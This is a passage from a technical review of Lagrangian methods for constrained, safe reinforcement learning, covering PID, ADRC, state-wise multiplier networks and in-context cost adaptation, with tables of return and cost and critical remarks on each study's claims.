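The table below compares a fixed multiplier, chosen from the curves to match the limit, with the ordinary gradient update and a PID update. Each entry gives the mean return and then the mean cost over the last 5% of training, with costs above the limit in bold. The last column shows the method with the highest return among those within the limit.

| Task | Limit | Fixed | Gradient | PID | Best |
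|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 43.4 / 3.9 | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 | fixed |
| Goal | 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / **27.5** | gradient |
| Button | 10 | 0.3 / **11.4** | 0.5 / 7.8 | 3.8 / **15.6** | gradient |
| Push | 10 | 0.9 / **11.9** | 0.6 / 8.9 | 2.0 / **10.7** | gradient |
| Circle | 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 | PID |
| Goal | 25 | 23.8 / **25.5** | 22.8 / **25.5** | 24.7 / **30.8** | none |
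| Button | 25 | 3.8 / 14.1 | 5.6 / **26.7** | 5.4 / 24.9 | PID |
| Push | 25 | 5.0 / **28.1** | 4.4 / **25.4** | 5.5 / 20.4 | PID |
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 / 6.3 | 1,683 / 24.5 | 1,444 / **26.6** | gradient |
| Walker2d | 25 | 2,669 / 3.0 | 3,128 / 22.6 | 3,132 / **29.8** | gradient |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 2,862 / 4.8 | 2,746 / 22.3 | 2,965 / 16.8 | PID |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602 / 0.5 | 3,387 / **27.8** | 3,332 / 18.6 | PID |
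| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 / **429** | 1,683 / 358 | 1,713 / 347 | PID |
| Walker2d | 400 | 4,334 / **410** | 3,400 / 382 | 4,089 / **418** | gradient |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 4,089 / 284 | 2,940 / 315 | 3,366 / 387 | fixed |
| Ant | 400 | 4,023 / **506** | 2,727 / 323 | 2,204 / 377 | gradient |

The gradient update performs best seven times, PID six times and the fixed multiplier twice. Walker2d is the only task on which the same method performs best at both limits. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update rule is consistently best and that papers should test several limits per task.

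Some of these wins are narrow. PID loses on Push at a limit of 10 because its mean cost is 0.7 above the limit, which is less than one standard error over the ten seeds. Allowing an excess of 1 would change the winner there and on Goal at a limit of 25. Individual runs can also exceed the limit when the mean is within it. On Button at 25, PID's mean cost is 24.9 with a standard deviation of 8.4 between seeds, so probably about half of the runs exceeded the limit.

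The methods differ more clearly in the size of their violations. The gradient update exceeds a limit by at most 2.8 on average, while PID exceeds the limit of 10 on Goal by 17.5.

PID's settings may be responsible. Spoor and colleagues tested only $K_P=K_I=0.0001$ with no derivative term, which they describe as the most common configuration in practice. With these gains, even an excess cost of 100 adds only 0.01 to the multiplier through the proportional term. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 in their main tests. The integral term is also slow: an excess of 10 at each of the 1,750 updates in a run would raise the multiplier by 1.75, while the gradient rule as written, with its rate of 0.035, would do that in five updates. The study is therefore weak evidence about how well proportional control damps oscillations, though it is good evidence that rankings depend on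 the limit.

The fixed multiplier is a poor substitute for the optimum. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, its mean cost is 284 with a standard deviation of 428. Seven runs near 0 and three near 930 would give about these figures. Such a split would be consistent with cautious and reckless policies having the same penalized return at the optimal multiplier. On Ant with a limit of 25, the mean return is −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, so at least one run must have failed badly.

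Raising the limit should never lower the best achievable return, because every policy that satisfies the old limit also satisfies the new one. Yet on Ant, when the limit rises from 25 to 400, the return falls from 3,387 to 2,727 under the gradient update and from 3,332 to 2,204 under PID. On Hopper, the return under the gradient update does not improve even when the limit is 16 times as high. The trained policies are evidently well below the optimum in these cases, and the ranking partly reflects how well PPO happened to train.

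Spoor and colleagues recommend two or three limits for each task, one in a steep part of the curve and one in a flatter part, such as 15 and 40 for Goal. Their own comparison used only five of the 17 recommended values. In a small test on Circle, soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old data, produced a different curve from PPO's, so the choice of limits may also depend on the learning algorithm.

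### Cancelling disturbances

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces PID with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), another engineering technique.

The first is a moving target $r(t)$, which starts at the current cost and gradually falls to the limit $d$. The controller follows this target instead of enforcing $d$ from the start. Suppose the cost starts at 60 and is steady, the limit is 25 and the speed setting is 0.1. The target is then 51 after 10 units of time, 39 after 20 and 26 after 50. The method allows some early violations to avoid a sudden jump in the multiplier.

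The second is an observer, a running estimate of everything other than the multiplier that is changing the cost, such as noise or the policy's own learning. The controller adds this estimate to the multiplier to cancel the disturbance. With $e=V_c-r$, the combined rule is

$$\lambda=(k_1+\omega k_2)\,e+(k_2+\omega)\,\dot e+\omega k_1\!\int\! e\,dt-\ddot r,$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are gains and $\omega$ sets how quickly the observer adapts. If the target stays at $d$, this is a PID rule with its three gains written in terms of $k_1$, $k_2$ and $\omega$. The new ingredients are thus the moving target and a formula that sets $\omega$ from the observed costs during training. (In the paper's model of training, a higher multiplier raises the cost. This must be a sign error, since the rule follows only if the multiplier lowers it.)

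The next table gives the percentage of violations during training on two tasks, with four learning algorithms.

| Algorithm | CarPush: ordinary / PID / ADRC | RacecarGoal: ordinary / PID / ADRC |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68 / 62 / 42 | 81 / 72 / 47 |
| TRPO | 55 / 45 / 29 | 64 / 49 / 34 |
| DDPG | 66 / 52 / 47 | 71 / 72 / 68 |
| TD3 | 81 / 70 / 41 | 75 / 73 / 71 |

ADRC has the fewest violations in every row, though the improvement on RacecarGoal is small for DDPG and TD3, which learn from stored data. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues removed either the moving target or the observer gain with PPO on RacecarGoal, violations rose from 33% to between 54% and 65%, still below PID's 79%.

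The paper's headline claims are larger reductions, of up to 74% in the number of violations, 89% in their size and 67% in average costs. These figures match a single comparison between PID and the best of three values of $k_1$, with PPO on RacecarGoal. In the main results for the same task and algorithm, the reductions relative to PID are 35%, 55% and 39%.

Fewer violations can also result from a more cautious policy. On the Swimmer task, ADRC with PPO lowered the final cost from 22.4 to 16.8 but also lowered the return from 30.1 to 29.4, which could be just another point on the same trade-off between cost and return. The results with TRPO are stronger evidence of an improvement, because ADRC lowered the cost from 21.3 to 19.0 and raised the return from 28.7 to 36.3. The findings of Spoor and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison at several cost limits, with PID gains tuned for each.

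### A multiplier for each state

A single multiplier penalises cost equally in every state, even if only a few are dangerous. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network that outputs a separate multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state. The constraint is stricter than in an ordinary CMDP because the expected future cost $F(s)$ must be within the limit from every starting state, not just on average across them.

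Earlier multiplier networks oscillated badly. Raising the penalty near a hazard changes the network's weights, which also changes the penalty in safe states nearby. The new method has two remedies:

- A quadratic penalty with weight $\rho$ makes the policy react to an excess cost before the multiplier has caught up.
- Instead of following the gradient of the multiplier's weights, the algorithm computes a target $\max\bigl(0,\lambda(s)+\rho F(s)\bigr)$ for each sampled state and fits the network to these targets.

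The weight $\rho$ grows by 1% whenever violations are too large, up to a cap of 5. The multiplier network trains only once every 200 policy steps, which gives the policy time to respond.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge and that any limit of the policies is optimal. But they assume that the return is concave in the policy, which is false even for the machine with two states. Their theory also requires zero future cost, so the Slater condition cannot hold. Their experiments instead allow a discounted future cost of up to 0.1. With $\gamma=0.99$, a violation that is sure to happen, lasts one step and has a cost of 1 is then acceptable only if it is at least 230 steps ahead.

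They combined the method with SAC and tested it on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds. They report the best overall balance of return and cost, and much smaller oscillations than with an ordinary multiplier network. Following the gradient instead of fitting targets increased the oscillations. The learned multipliers also made physical sense, since the area of high penalties around an obstacle grew with the robot's speed, in line with its braking distance.

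The claim to outperform other methods is harder to assess. Most of the other methods use one multiplier for the whole task. The main comparison uses a single tolerance, so it gives only one point on each method's frontier, and Spoor and colleagues found that the ranking of methods can change with the limit. The listed budget of four million steps also puts methods that discard old data, such as CRPO, at a disadvantage. Spoor and colleagues trained PPO for almost nine times as long. The comparison with the earlier multiplier network is more convincing because both methods use SAC and the same kind of constraint.

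Zhang, Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier version of the study by Spoor and colleagues for the claim that PID often fails to beat the gradient update. In the revised study, that claim is based on one PID configuration with very small controller gains.

### Adjusting the multiplier after training

All these methods tune the multiplier while the policy is still learning. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) tunes it while a trained policy is in use. The policy is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Its weights stay fixed, and it adapts to an unfamiliar task by reading the record of its earlier attempts. During training, it learns to imitate a teacher that searches for a hidden goal or speed limit and then uses what it found.

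Their method, A-Lag, adds a second output that predicts the immediate cost $\hat c$ of each action. In use, it multiplies each action's probability by $e^{-\lambda\hat c}$ and rescales. The multiplier starts at 0, and after each episode with cost $C$ and budget $B$ it becomes

$$\lambda+\eta\,\frac{C-B}{B_{\max}},$$

clipped to a range from 0 to $\lambda_{\max}$. For example, suppose $\eta=1$, $B_{\max}=15$, the budget is 5 and the first episode costs 11. The multiplier rises to 0.4. If two actions were equally likely and have predicted costs of 0 and 1, the costly one now has a probability of 40%.

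This is integral control again, with one update per episode. For a fixed history, a larger $\lambda$ can't raise the expected predicted cost of the next action. But the prediction covers only one step, so an action that leads to danger later may not be penalized, and the agent isn't guaranteed to stay within its budget.

Kwon and colleagues compared A-Lag with the same kind of policy without the cost output or the multiplier, using three seeds:

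| Environment | Change in final return | Change in share of episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom (grid with a hidden goal) | 5–7% lower | −4.9 points |
| PointGoal | 5–7% lower | −0.2 points |
| CarGoal | 5–7% lower | −4.3 points |
| HalfCheetah | 6% higher | +3.5 points |
| Ant | 18% lower | −17.2 points |

The mean cost fell in all five environments, but A-Lag mostly traded return for safety and did not achieve both a higher return and fewer violations in any of them.

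On Ant, much of the drop in budget violations occurred without the multiplier. With $\lambda$ held at 0, the separately trained A-Lag policy exceeded its budget in 21% of episodes, compared with 36% for the policy without the cost output. The multiplier lowered the rate to 18% but raised the average excess per episode from 1.6 to 2.2, because the remaining violations were larger.

Kwon and colleagues drew a new budget for every test, for example between 10 and 50 in the navigation tasks, so their results don't depend on one convenient budget. But they average over all budgets, so a method that does well with generous budgets and badly with tight ones could get the same score as one that does equally well with both.
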